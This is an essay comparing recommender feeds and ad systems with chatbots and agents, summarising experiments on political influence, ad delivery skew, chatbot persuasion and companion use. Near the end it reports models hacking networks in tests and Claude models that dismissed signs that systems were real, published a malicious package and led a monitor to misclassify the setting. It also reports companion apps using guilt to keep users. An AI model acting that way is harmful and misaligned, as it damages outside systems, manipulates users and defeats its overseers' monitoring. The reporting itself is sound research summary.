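A system can have great optimisation power over a narrow set of outcomes and still be unable to cause a catastrophe. This is a reason to compare feeds with language-model agents (language models that use tools to carry out tasks) on more than the size of their effects.

Feeds and ad systems have wider reach than agents. One update to Meta's ad ranker can affect trillions of decisions a day, and a tiny bias in each can add up. An agent usually works on one task for one person or company, but its developer can run many copies, and a flaw in the model will be in all of them.

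Agents usually have a longer time horizon than rankers. A typical ranker scores one item at a time, and its slower effects come from retraining, as they did in the sleep campaign. An agent can take a step that is useless in itself because it makes a later one possible. Shah thought recommender systems lacked this kind of planning. Recommenders that use reinforcement learning fall in between.

They also differ in what they can do. A feed can only put existing posts in order, and it can cause harm only through what people do after seeing them. If its top-ranked post is removed, it just shows the next one. An agent with access to a computer can write and run a program or send an email, and if something blocks its way, it may find another route, as Flint's robot does when it lifts the ball over the barrier.

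Agents are also much easier to retarget than ranking models. Anyone with access to an agent can give it a new goal by typing a sentence. An operator can switch a feed from likes to replies by editing a weight, but only because the model already predicts both. To make the feed optimise for sleep, engineers would have to collect data on users' sleep and train a model to predict it. A stolen ranking model would give thieves a good predictor of clicks on one company's platform, whereas they could use a stolen agent for whatever task they chose.

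## What experiments show about the influence of feeds and advertising

In a randomised experiment, researchers give a randomly chosen group a different feed or set of ads and compare them with the other participants, who keep the default.

### Turning X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, X users could choose between two feeds. The chronological feed, under the "Following" tab, showed posts from the accounts a user followed, newest first. The algorithmic feed, under the "For you" tab, was the default. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) used this choice to run an experiment without X's help. They recruited active US users through the polling company YouGov, randomly assigned each to one of the two feeds, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The final survey was completed by 4,965 people, about 85% of whom said they had mostly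 or always kept to their assigned feed.

The study combined two experiments, which tested the effects of switching the algorithmic feed on and off. About a quarter of the participants (1,206) had been using the chronological feed, and some of them switched to the algorithmic one. The other 3,759 had been using the algorithmic feed, and some of them switched to the chronological one.

Switching the algorithm on moved political opinions to the right. Compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed, those who switched were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues important to Republicans, such as inflation, immigration and crime. They were 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable (about 25% did, against 20%). They were also 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. On an index combining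 all the questions about policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21).

Neither party loyalty nor affective polarisation (the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one) changed detectably. The shift in opinion seems to have come from Republicans and independents rather than Democrats, but the sample was too small to test this reliably.

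Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on any of these opinions. A shortage of data can't explain this, because the group that started with the algorithm on was three times as large as the group that started with it off.

To find out why the two results differed, Gauthier and colleagues had several hundred participants install a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their feeds. Posts in the algorithmic feed had 13,212 likes on average, against 2,781 in the chronological one. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological feed, while the share of liberal posts was one percentage point higher in the algorithmic feed. The biggest difference was in posts from news organisations, which made up 26.7% of the chronological feed but 11.3% of the algorithmic one. Political activists' posts made up 21.5% of the chronological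 feed and 27.3% of the algorithmic one.

People who switched the algorithm on also started following different accounts. By the end of the experiment, 11.7% of them followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. People who switched the algorithm off mostly kept following the same accounts, so their chronological feed was full of posts from accounts that the algorithm might have introduced to them before they switched. The researchers also calculated that if the people who switched the algorithm on had returned to a chronological feed at the end, its share of posts from conservative accounts would have been 9 percentage points higher than in the chronological feeds of people who never switched.

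Another field experiment, *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), supports part of this explanation. Researchers gave young American adults quiz incentives to follow particular video creators during the 2024 election campaign. Following progressive creators moved their policy attitudes to the left. So the accounts people follow can change their opinions, at least when they have an incentive to pay attention.

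The explanation still has gaps. People on the chronological feed had chosen it, and they were older and better educated than the rest. The results held after the data were reweighted to make the groups similar in age and education, but an unmeasured trait, such as a desire for control, could make people both choose the chronological feed and react differently to the algorithm. The experiment also did not turn the algorithm on and then off for the same people, which would have tested directly whether the effect lasts. The share of people following a conservative account rose by less than the share with changed views on Zelensky, so the posts that the algorithm itself selected probably changed some people's views.

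The results also show why a feed's influence on opinion can be separate from its optimisation power. Switching the algorithm on raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations, the shift used in the worked example of a month's engagement above. If the feed's objective is engagement, that number measures its optimisation power. The political shift may be a side effect. Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), takes the view that the algorithm amplified whatever was most engaging, which in the United States in 2023 happened to be more conservative. On this reading, the same software could push opinion to the left in another country, and its optimisation power would not indicate the direction.

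### The 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram

Before the X experiment, the best evidence suggested that feed ranking had little effect on politics. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment run with Meta during the 2020 US election. The experiment moved a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the usual ranked feed to a chronological one for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but their polarisation, political knowledge and other key attitudes did not change significantly.

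Compared with the ranked feed, the chronological feed cut uncivil content on Facebook by almost half but raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds (Iyer, 2023, *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*). Such effects could partly cancel each other out.

Another explanation for the null result, from Gauthier and colleagues, is that Guess and colleagues only switched the algorithm off. On X, switching it off had no effect either, even though switching it on changed people's opinions. The 2020 result could therefore mean that Facebook's ranking never influenced its users' politics, or that it did so years earlier by affecting whom they followed. To find out which, researchers would need to study people who had not already spent years with a ranked feed.

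The same problem affects the other feed experiments in the project. UT Austin's *First findings shed light on role of social media algorithms* (2023) describes two that ran for three months. One removed reshared posts, and the other showed people fewer posts from sources that shared their politics. Iyer reports that the second reduced exposure to like-minded sources by about a third but had no measurable effect on any of eight political attitudes. However, the participants kept their friends, groups and pages, and any opinions they had already formed from them.

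Facebook may also be less political than X. If little of a feed is political, reordering it can't change anyone's politics much. Links to political news made up 3.9% of what American adults saw on Facebook during the study period, whereas about half the posts in the X experiment were political. The X figure is broader because it includes any post about politics, but the gap is large.

Meta's involvement is a weaker explanation for the null results. Michael Wagner, whom the project appointed to observe the collaboration, wrote that "Meta set the agenda in ways that affected the overall independence of the researchers", but he also judged the studies rigorous and carefully checked. The X experiment, which had no company partner, reproduced the null result from switching the algorithm off.

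In another part of the 2020 project, *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election* (Allcott and Gentzkow, 2024) studied people who deactivated their accounts before the election. They took part in politics less, mainly because they did less of it online, and those who left Facebook knew less about general news. Gauthier and colleagues point out that deactivation removes followed accounts as well as the algorithm, which could explain why quitting has political effects when removing the ranking doesn't. But quitting also removes friends' messages, groups and adverts, so its effects are weak evidence about the recommender system alone.

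### Changing the order of posts

Both of these experiments compared a company's algorithm with a chronological feed, but researchers can also test a ranking rule they write themselves. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues built a browser extension that intercepted a user's X feed and reordered it within about three seconds. Northeastern Global News' *New research reveals algorithms' hidden political power* reported that *Science* published the work in November 2025.

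The extension sent each feed to a server, where a language model checked every political post for eight kinds of hostile or antidemocratic content. These included contempt for the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post counted as hostile if it contained at least four of the eight. By this standard, about a tenth of the average participant's feed was hostile.

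During the 2024 election campaign, 1,256 people completed the ten-day study. The extension changed nothing for the first three days. For the next seven, it moved hostile posts far down the feeds of one group, which cut that group's exposure to them by 91%. In a parallel experiment, it inserted hostile posts from other participants' feeds, which raised exposure by 23%. Each experiment had its own control group with an unaltered feed.

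Participants rated the opposing party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). People who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, and people who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder than theirs. Both estimates are imprecise, and the confidence interval for the first runs from 0.15 to 4.06. But two separate experiments are unlikely to have produced such similar shifts in opposite directions by chance. Piccardi and colleagues compare each shift to about three years of change in American partisan feeling. Most participants did not notice that the extension had affected their feeds, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

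These results show that the order of posts can affect how people feel about their opponents, but not that X's own algorithm makes people more hostile, since the control groups used that algorithm too. Gauthier and colleagues tested X's algorithm against a chronological feed and found no effect on affective polarisation. The two findings are compatible because cutting hostile posts by 91% is a drastic change, while X's algorithm raised the share of political posts by only about four percentage points.

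In Piccardi and colleagues' data, political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. This suggests that a feed that maximises engagement would spread hostility mainly by showing more political posts. Reordering the posts had no measurable effect on how long people spent on X or how often they liked and reposted things.

A larger test followed. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used a similar extension to change the feeds of Facebook, Reddit and X users for up to six months around the 2024 election. They analysed 9,386 people, whom they had assigned at random to a control group or to one of five new ranking algorithms:

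- one raised constructive posts, such as those that showed curiosity or compassion
- one did the same and also lowered insulting or outraged posts
- one replaced some political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans
- one replaced them with posts that a language model expected both sides to value
- one added news from 95 credible sources across the political spectrum.

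Taken together, the five algorithms narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other party by about 1.5 degrees. People became warmer towards their opponents but also cooler towards their own side. The effect on the researchers' full polarisation index was 0.027 standard deviations. Only the algorithm that lowered insulting posts and the one that added news had significant effects on their own.

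The researchers named ten main outcomes in advance and found effects on three. If the outcomes were independent, testing ten at a 5% threshold would produce at least one false positive by chance alone in about four studies out of ten, so the small polarisation result would not be very convincing by itself. It is easier to believe because Piccardi and colleagues found an effect of similar size with a different ranking rule. The new algorithms had no detectable effect on news knowledge, empathy for opponents or support for political violence. People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

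The effects on time spent differed by platform. Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and time on Reddit by 0.2, as expected if the companies had already tuned their feeds to hold attention. But on X, the academics' browser extension increased time spent by 0.32 minutes a day. Either X's feed has an objective other than maximising time spent, or its ranking is further from the best possible than the company's resources would suggest.

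### Who sees an advertisement

Ad-ranking systems can also produce results that nobody intended. An advertiser chooses a target audience, but the platform decides which members of that audience see the ad. Researchers call any unintended imbalance in who sees the ad "skew", and they look for it by buying ads themselves.

For *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) spent more than $8,500 on Facebook ads. They gave competing ads the same target audience and changed only the content or the budget. Their ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white. Ads for supermarket cashier jobs reached an audience that was 85% female, and ads for jobs at taxi companies reached one that was 75% Black.

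They traced the skew to two causes, the ad auction and Facebook's prediction of who would find an ad relevant. When they ran identical ads with different budgets, the audience was more than 55% male for the lowest budgets and less than 45% male for the highest. Advertisers evidently competed more for women, so ads with small budgets lost more of the auctions to reach them. The effect of predicted relevance showed in ads with different content. An ad about bodybuilding went to an audience that was over 80% male, and one about cosmetics to an audience that was over 90% female.

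Such predictions could reflect how the first viewers reacted. To test this, Ali and colleagues made stereotypically male and female images more than 98% transparent, so that people saw blank white squares but the files kept the original image data. Facebook still delivered the ads with male images and the ads with female images to different audiences. Viewers could not see the difference, so software must have classified the images and predicted who would like them.

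In *Into the Unknown*, a recent audit of real ads rather than test ads, Corpus and Koenecke (2026) worked with a US state agency that was advertising help for small businesses on Google Search. Women owned fewer businesses than men in the state, and the agency wanted its ads to reach both equally. It ran two campaigns that differed only in their objective. The agency told Google to maximise clicks on the ad in one campaign and conversions in the other. Conversions here meant further clicks on useful links within the agency's website.

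Over 31 weeks, men received 55% of the views in the clicks campaign (excluding people whose gender Google had not inferred). In the conversions campaign they received 48.6%, with no consistent skew from week to week. Men clicked on the ad more often, so showing it to them helps a system maximise clicks. Corpus and Koenecke think this is a likely cause, but they can't observe Google's auction to confirm it.

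The agency then split its money equally between ads aimed at men and ads aimed at women. Spending became almost exactly equal, but men still received 52.2% of the views because views by women cost more. This approach also excluded everyone whose gender Google had not inferred. When the agency let Google show the ads to those people too, costs fell, but men's share of the views was 54.7%, almost its original level.

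After a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice, Meta began adjusting advertisers' bids during housing campaigns to correct skew in who sees the ads, and it later did the same for job and credit ads. The system compares the people who see an ad with the people who could have seen it. If men and women each account for half of the eligible views but men get 40% of the actual ones, the "variance" is 0.1, because a tenth of the views would have to move from women to men.

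*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) compared the same real ads with and without Meta's correction. The correction reduced the variance but raised the cost of reaching each person, so fewer people saw the ad for the same money. The settlement's measure does not prevent this, because it counts views rather than people. Showing an ad for a flat to one woman twice improves the score as much as showing it to two women. Giving each group its own budget reached more people in every group than Meta's correction did, and cost less.

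All of these audits measure who sees an ad, but not how many people missed a job or a home as a result. That number would depend on what else those people saw and whether they would have applied.

### What advertisements change

The largest experiment on political ads, reported in *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026), found no detectable effect. The study included 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. For the six weeks before the 2020 US election, the researchers removed political ads from the feeds of randomly chosen users, and Meta replaced them with other ads. The average Facebook user in the control group saw 23 political ads a week.

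Removing these ads did not detectably change what people knew, how polarised they were, whether they thought the election was legitimate, whether they voted or whom they supported. The experiment was large enough to rule out effects larger than 0.043 standard deviations on polarisation and knowledge. By comparison, switching on X's algorithm shifted opinions on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations.

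Allcott and colleagues found that campaigns showed the ads mainly to their own supporters. Appeals for money made up 46% of the views of presidential ads, while ads meant to persuade made up only 26%.

The null result also leaves room for ads to be worth buying, because cheap ads can pay for themselves even when their effect is too small to detect in tens of thousands of people. Democrats mostly saw Democratic ads and Republicans mostly saw Republican ones, so the researchers could estimate what each side gained from its own spending. Seeing the ads was associated with a gain of 0.020 net votes per person for that person's party, and the extra ads cost about $1.39 per person, which works out to 14 net votes per $1,000. The confidence interval runs from about −1 to 30, so the true figure could well be zero. But Facebook ads could also do better than television, which an earlier study estimated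 to return about six votes per $1,000.

The experiment tested the ads more than the software that delivers them. For a separate group, Meta removed only the ads that campaigns had targeted using their own data, such as lists of supporters. This came closest to testing the software's targeting. These ads made up 62% of the political ads people saw, and removing them had no significant effect either, after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they tested. A direct test of the ad-ranking system would keep the same ads and target audience, and compare viewers chosen by Meta's system with viewers chosen at random.

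To study purchases, companies compare versions of their ranking software. Xiong and colleagues, for example, reported a 4.3% rise in conversions from Meta's new ad ranker. This shows that ranking affects how many conversions the system records, but some buyers might have bought the product anyway. Suppose one person has a 10% chance of buying a pair of shoes whether or not she sees the ad, while the ad raises another person's chance from 1% to 3%. A system that selects the most likely buyer will show the ad to the first person and record more purchases, even though only the second person's behaviour depends on the ad. To measure what ads change, an experimenter has to withhold them from a random group of people and count that group's purchases too.

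### Wellbeing

The feed experiments give little sign that ranking affects adults' general wellbeing. Gauthier and colleagues found no significant change after seven weeks, whichever way people switched feeds, and Stray and colleagues found none after several months of altered feeds on three platforms. Piccardi and colleagues did find an immediate effect on mood. When asked how they felt while scrolling, people who saw more hostile posts rated their anger about five points higher on a 100-point scale and their sadness about four points higher. The difference was no longer significant in the survey at the end of the study.

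These findings can't settle the debate about teenagers because the participants were adults, and their average age in the X experiment was about 50. Teenagers may use different apps, see different posts and respond to them differently.

The findings also concern ranking, not social media as a whole, because the control groups kept using the same platforms. The same distinction matters in studies of teenagers. If teenagers felt better after a study asked them to quit an app, the cause could be the ranked feed, but it could also be fewer messages from classmates or more sleep. To isolate the recommender system, researchers would have to leave the teenagers on the app and change only how it chooses posts. They would also need to record when the teenagers used it, because ranking can affect when people use an app as well as what they see. Luo and colleagues' sleep campaign showed this effect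 on timing, as its promoted videos led people to use an app more late at night.

### What these experiments cannot show

None of the feed experiments lasted longer than about six months, while many people have used ranked feeds for a decade or more. The effects could grow with time, since each newly followed account changes what a person sees later, or they could fade as people get used to the content. Stray and colleagues think they measured a stable effect, because industry experience suggests that users take about three months to adjust to a new algorithm. That may be true of habits such as time spent on a platform, but political opinions could take longer to settle.

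A more basic problem is that these experiments change the feeds of a few thousand people and leave the rest of the platform alone. Let *Y* be a person's opinion, let *T* be 1 if that person's feed changes and 0 if it doesn't, and let *S* be the share of all users whose feeds change. A simple model is

*Y* = *a* + *bT* + *cS*.

Here *b* is the effect of a person's own feed, and *c* is the effect of living among people whose feeds have changed. In an experiment, *S* is close to zero for everybody, so the difference between the two groups is *b*. If the company changed the feed for all its users, the effect would be *b* + *c*. In Stray and colleagues' experiment, *b* was a reduction of about 1.5 degrees in the gap between the parties. The full effect would be three times what they measured if *c* were a further reduction of 3 degrees, and zero if *c* were an increase of 1.5 degrees.

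Stray and colleagues expect *c* to have the same sign as *b*. They cite research in which less polarised users went on to like and share less polarising posts, which their friends would then see. They think their estimate is also too low because they could not change feeds on phones, where most people use social media. Both arguments are plausible, but their experiment could not test either.

People who don't use the platform have no feed to change, so for them *b* is zero and any influence comes through *c*. In comments to Science Media Centre Spain, the philosopher Belén Laspra notes that only about 21% of American adults say they use X, but that these users include many journalists and politicians, who carry what they see there into newspapers and parliamentary debates. If the algorithm changes which stories reporters notice, it can influence readers who have never opened the app. An experiment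 would not detect this influence, because the treatment and control groups read the same newspapers.

The same is true of what people produce. A politician who learns that angry posts spread further may write more of them, and a newspaper may choose its headlines in the same way. Even people with a chronological feed then see angrier material. Stray and colleagues think this could matter even more than the effects of users on one another. To measure this effect, a platform would have to change its ranking for whole countries, or for large groups of people who mostly follow each other, and then compare both what they post and what they believe.

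## What experiments show about the influence of chatbots

In most experiments on chatbots and politics, unlike in the feed experiments, researchers instruct the chatbot to change people's minds. A single conversation of a few minutes then shifts opinions more than weeks on a different feed usually do.

### How far a conversation moves opinion

In the largest study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues instructed 19 language models to argue for positions on 707 British political issues, and collected 76,977 responses from adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation of two to ten turns with a model. A single 200-word message from GPT-4o (an OpenAI model from 2024) moved opinions by 6.1 points compared with a control group, and a conversation with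 the same model moved them by about 9.

The researchers then found that ten times as much training compute made a model about 1.6 points more persuasive. Post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves, could matter more, since two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points.

The researchers also built a second model that predicted how much each possible reply would change the user's mind. At every turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points for the open-source models, and it made a small model that can run on a laptop about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

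Telling the model about a user's opinions, age or party raised the effect by only 0.43 points on average, from a base of 8.5, and no method of personalisation added more than one point. This is surprising if you expect chatbots to influence people the way ad-ranking systems do, by matching the message to the person.

Models moved opinions most when researchers told them to provide facts and evidence. These models shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to the user's moral values was less effective than this basic instruction to persuade, and so was deep canvassing, a technique in which campaigners listen at length and share personal stories.

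But when the researchers asked the March 2025 version of GPT-4o for facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed, and that 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. The false claims don't seem to be what persuades people, because a model was no more convincing when the researchers told it to make things up. Models probably make more mistakes simply because they make more claims.

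After a month, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), a companion study in *Nature*, tested opinions about candidates, which are usually harder to change. More than 2,300 Americans chatted with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. The conversations lasted about six minutes, according to *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* (Petrova, 2025). Among the Americans, Trump supporters who talked to the pro-Harris model shifted most, moving 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect of a typical political ad. In Canada and Poland, similar conversations moved opposing voters by about 10 points. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) puts the overall US effect at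 2 to 3 points and reports that about a third of it remained a month later.

A referee noted in the study's peer review file, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), that someone who moves from 100 to 98 on such a scale has not changed sides. Changes in stated voting intentions partly answer this objection, though nobody checked how participants actually voted. After the conversation, the share of participants who said they would vote for Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points in the pro-Harris group, and Trump's share rose by 1.4 points in the pro-Trump group.

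The Canadian experiment also supports the finding about facts. A model arguing for the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, raised his share of intended votes by 7.2 points. When the researchers told it to avoid facts and evidence, the gain was 2.5 points.

### Does seeming human help?

The experiments suggest that chatbots persuade people by means other than seeming human, which weakens one reason to worry about human-like design.

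In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared language models with human persuaders without telling participants which one they were talking to. The models beat 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6 points. They also raised more money than professional fundraisers. Each participant could give away part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control group, those who talked to a model gave 21 pence more, and those who talked to a fundraiser gave 7 pence more.

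The debaters took a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, while the models wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers forced the models to write at the debaters' speed and length, the models lost 4.2 points of persuasive effect and only tied with debaters who had practised against AI. Participants rated these slower models 7.5 points more human-like. The restriction also cut the number of factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12, so the result doesn't show that seeming human makes a model less persuasive. But any benefit from seeming more human was too small to make up for the missing claims.

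*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) reports a more direct test. A chatbot argued that undocumented immigrants should pay the same college fees as other residents of their state. It told some participants that it was an AI and others that it was a human. Its effect differed between the two groups by 0.00 points on a five-point scale, with a standard error of 0.033.

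Chen and colleagues also found chatbots about as persuasive as campaign videos, which seems to conflict with Lin and colleagues' result. One reason may be that Chen and colleagues made people watch the videos attentively, while Lin and colleagues compared their chatbot with estimates from earlier research on ads. Another may be that Chen and colleagues based their chatbot's instructions on training materials for canvassers, a style that was less persuasive than a simple instruction in the *Science* study.

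### Paid participants and ordinary users

All these experiments paid people to have a conversation. Chen and colleagues bought ads on Meta's platforms to find out how many people would otherwise talk to a political chatbot. One ad offered a dollar for a chat, and 8,253 people saw it. Only 73 of them, or 0.9%, sent the chatbot two or more messages.

Chen and colleagues estimated that a campaign would pay between $48 and $74 for each vote it gained through a chatbot, compared with $100 through video ads. This ranking depends on a guess about how much of a video's effect in a survey would remain on YouTube. They asked 12 experts, whose median answer was 14% and lowest was 1%. They used the lowest figure for videos but assumed that a chatbot would keep all of its effect. If videos keep 14%, video ads cost only about $7 per vote, much less than the chatbot.

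Paid participants also behave differently from ordinary users. They have set aside time, and no rival campaign interrupts them. Chen and colleagues found that people recruited through a survey company engaged more with the chatbot than people who came from the ads. The *Nature* referee pointed out that people who agree to talk to an AI may also be more open to its arguments.

Ordinary users usually open a chatbot for their own reasons, such as a tax question, and nobody has told the chatbot to persuade them. They may also distrust it. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was less successful at correcting people's misconceptions about economics when they thought it was politically biased. If a campaign used a chatbot, its rivals would have a strong incentive to call the chatbot biased.

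On the other hand, participants in the *Science* study only had to complete two turns to be paid, but they averaged seven. Ordinary users may also return every day for years, which could build trust that a one-off experiment can't measure.

### A worked comparison with a feed

To compare the two kinds of system, suppose people rate an opinion from 0 to 100 and their ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points. Switching on X's algorithm moved opinions on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations over seven weeks, or 3 points on this scale. Assume this effect applies to all X users, about 21% of American adults, and lasts as long as they keep using the feed.

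In a 2026 study, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months after a conversation with a chatbot. The conversation had moved these people by 12.9 points at the time, and 1.9 points remained. A first estimate of a chatbot campaign's effect can assume that the campaign recruits people with ads and that 0.88% of adults respond, the rate Chen and colleagues found.

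The average shift across all adults is then the share reached multiplied by the shift per person reached:

| System | Share of adults reached | Shift per person reached | Average shift across all adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| X's feed, after seven weeks | 21% | 3.0 | 0.63 |
| Chatbot with recruits from ads, straight after one conversation | 0.88% | 12.9 | 0.11 |
| The same, five to ten months later | 0.88% | 1.9 | 0.02 |
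| Chatbot with the feed's reach, straight after one conversation | 21% | 12.9 | 2.71 |
| The same, five to ten months later | 21% | 1.9 | 0.40 |

One chatbot conversation is four times as powerful as seven weeks of the feed, but if the chatbot's users are recruited through ads, the feed's total immediate effect is over five times the chatbot's. If the chatbot reaches as many people as the feed, its total effect is larger at first but smaller some months later. To match the feed, it would have to reach about 5% of adults at first, or about 33% after the effect has faded.

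Repeated conversations could make up for the fading. Suppose people have one every month, 40% of the effect survives from each month to the next, and every conversation adds the full 12.9 points. The effect remaining just before the next conversation would approach

12.9 × 0.4 ÷ (1 − 0.4) = 8.6 points.

The chatbot would then match the feed by reaching about 7% of adults. This probably overstates the chatbot's influence, since later conversations would repeat arguments and no experiment has tested whether the effects add up. The assumption of steady decay is also a simplification. If only 40% of the effect survived each month, almost nothing would be left after ten months, but Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that 14% remained, typically after ten months.

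In each of these cases the result depends mainly on how many people have the conversation. A campaign that has to recruit strangers reaches too few people. But hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, so a company that instructed its popular chatbot to argue for one side would not need to recruit anyone. A chatbot's political influence therefore depends more on who controls it and what they tell it to do than on how well it argues.

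The feed's true effect could also be zero, which would fit the 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram. The chatbot would then have more influence, however few people it reaches. But the table leaves out one advantage of the feed, which is that its 3 points are an average over many questions, while the chatbot's 12.9 points apply only to the issue in the conversation.

### Companionship and heavy use

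The evidence conflicts on whether companion chatbots make their users lonelier or more dependent. *CoMPASS* (2026), which presents a test of how chatbots respond to users who become attached to them, cites several studies that link companion use to greater loneliness on average and to growing emotional dependence in some users. It also cites studies in which chatbots reduced loneliness about as much as human contact did.

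Both effects can occur in the same person. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes research that identified a group of "satisfied dependents", who reported less loneliness but more problematic use. It also describes users of the companion app Replika who felt intense loss when the company changed or ended the relationship. Users are less likely to grieve when a feed suddenly changes.

Lonely people may be more likely to seek out a companion chatbot, so a link between use and loneliness doesn't show which causes the other. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. Of the 1,182 people who answered the first survey, 439 answered another about a year later. Sustained use for companionship predicted lower wellbeing, apparently because these users spent less time with other people. This is stronger evidence than a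 single survey because it follows the same people over time. But someone who lost touch with friends for another reason could have turned to a chatbot and also become unhappier. Nearly two-thirds of the participants also dropped out, and a statistical correction can only partly make up for their absence.

Randomised trials avoid the bias that arises when people choose for themselves whether to use a companion. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes one that assigned 183 people either to chat with an AI companion or to play word games every day for 21 days. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming. This is evidence against the idea that companion chatbots are addictive for everyone. It is weaker evidence about the people most at risk, because a trial assigns companions to people who might never have looked for one.

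Heavy use is even harder to study. Fang and colleagues, whose trial *CoMPASS* cites, randomly assigned people to different kinds of chatbot and conversation but let them decide how long to chat, so a link between long chats and loneliness has the same weakness as one found in a survey. To measure the effect of heavy use directly, researchers would have to assign some people to use a chatbot for hours a day, which would be hard to justify if they suspect it does harm.

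### Models that act

Language models can also do damage without influencing anybody's opinions or feelings. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (December 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated company network in all 12 of its attempts, with no human help. The network's designers had reviewed its security and had not deliberately left a way in.

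The conditions favoured the model. The institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The result shows what the model can do, but it doesn't show that a member of the public could easily get it to do the same.

In September 2026 Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In the worst case, a model published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed.

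Anthropic found two faults in the models, which tended to explain away evidence that their surroundings were real and would cause harm to finish a task. When researchers edited the record of the worst case to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model usually continued, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable. Its reasoning also led an automated monitor to classify the setting as simulated. In a simulated version of the exercise, newer models took a severely harmful action in about 30% of attempts, compared with about 80% for the model in the original incident. Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had hidden their actions or pursued goals beyond the assigned task.

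In both findings the models acted on computers, so a persona with a name, a voice or a friendly manner would not have made the attacks more effective. The models also planned over many steps in unfamiliar surroundings, which Shah thought recommender systems could not do.

### How chatbots and feeds are merging

The persuasion tool in the *Science* study works much like a feed, but it ranks candidate replies by their likely effect on the user's opinion. Choosing the best of 12 replies amounts to log₂ 12, or about 3.6 bits, of optimisation power under the outcome-counting measure. If a company trained such a tool to predict how long the user will stay, its chatbot would optimise every reply for engagement.

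The business models are becoming similar too. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in early 2026. Since December 2025, Meta has in most countries used people's conversations with its AI assistant to help choose the posts and ads they see. The assistant therefore also collects data for the ad-ranking system, and someone who asks it about baby names may later see an ad for a pram.

Language models are also used in feeds, as in X's Grok-based ranker. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues note that language models write a growing share of social media posts, and that users call on them during public political arguments. A language model might write a post, a ranker based on another might show it to a reader, and the reader might ask a chatbot whether it is true. An investigation into harm from such a post would be hard to classify as scrutiny of either a chatbot or a feed.

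Human-like features can themselves be used to keep users engaged. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes an audit of six major companion apps, five of which used manipulative messages to keep users talking when they said goodbye. Some messages tried to make users feel guilty, while others hinted at what they would miss or described physically holding them back. In an experiment on members of the general public, these tactics significantly increased engagement. Unlike autoplay on a video app, the guilt tactic depends on users feeling, at least briefly, that they are disappointing someone.

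The same feature can increase both human-likeness and optimisation power, which complicates the test of which one scrutiny follows. Acting hurt helped companion apps keep their users, for example, although claiming to be human did not make Chen and colleagues' chatbot more persuasive. A law that bans apps from begging people to stay would restrict both a human-like feature and an engagement technique.

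## Whether a human-like design or description changes how risky a system seems

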